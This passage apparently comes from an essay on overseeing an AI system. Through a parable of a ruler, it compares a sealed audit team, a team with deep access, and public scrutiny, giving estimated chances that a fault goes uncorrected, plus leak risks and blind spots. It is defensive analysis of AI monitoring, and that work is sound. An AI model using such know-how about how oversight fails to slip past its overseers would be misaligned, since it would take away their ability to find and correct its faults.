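The sealed team and the team with deep access are the same size, so the difference in risk depends almost entirely on how they work. If each member of the sealed team had a 15% chance of reporting the fault, the chance that it stays uncorrected would fall from 88% to 66%. If the ruler also acted on nine reports in ten, it would fall to 39%. If people with different methods also joined the team and cut the chance of a shared blind spot to 10%, it would fall to 22%. Better access accounts for only part of this improvement, and a ruler who hired excellent investigators but kept ignoring them would waste much of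 their work. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are an early version of the team with deep access, though in some cases they have less access.

The table gives its leak risk as 10%, the same as the sealed team's, but people with deep access know more, so a leak by one of them could do more damage. The ruler can reduce that damage by letting them inspect the system on his own computers and take nothing away.

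Public scrutiny does well because there are so many outsiders, even though each has only a tiny chance of finding the fault. None of them can see the internal records, so their shared blind spot in the table is larger than that of the team with deep access. If it were 10%, public scrutiny would do slightly better than the team. Another drawback is that enemies and dishonest officials can also read whatever the government publishes.

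The ruler can use both the team and the public to find faults. If their blind spots are independent, this would reduce the chance of an uncorrected fault to about 12%. He could keep the scoring method secret and still publish how many officials complained about their scores and how many of those his police later arrested. A journalist with no knowledge of AI might notice that the two numbers were suspiciously close. The ruler would then have to let the journalist publish this and let his own investigators tell him it was true.
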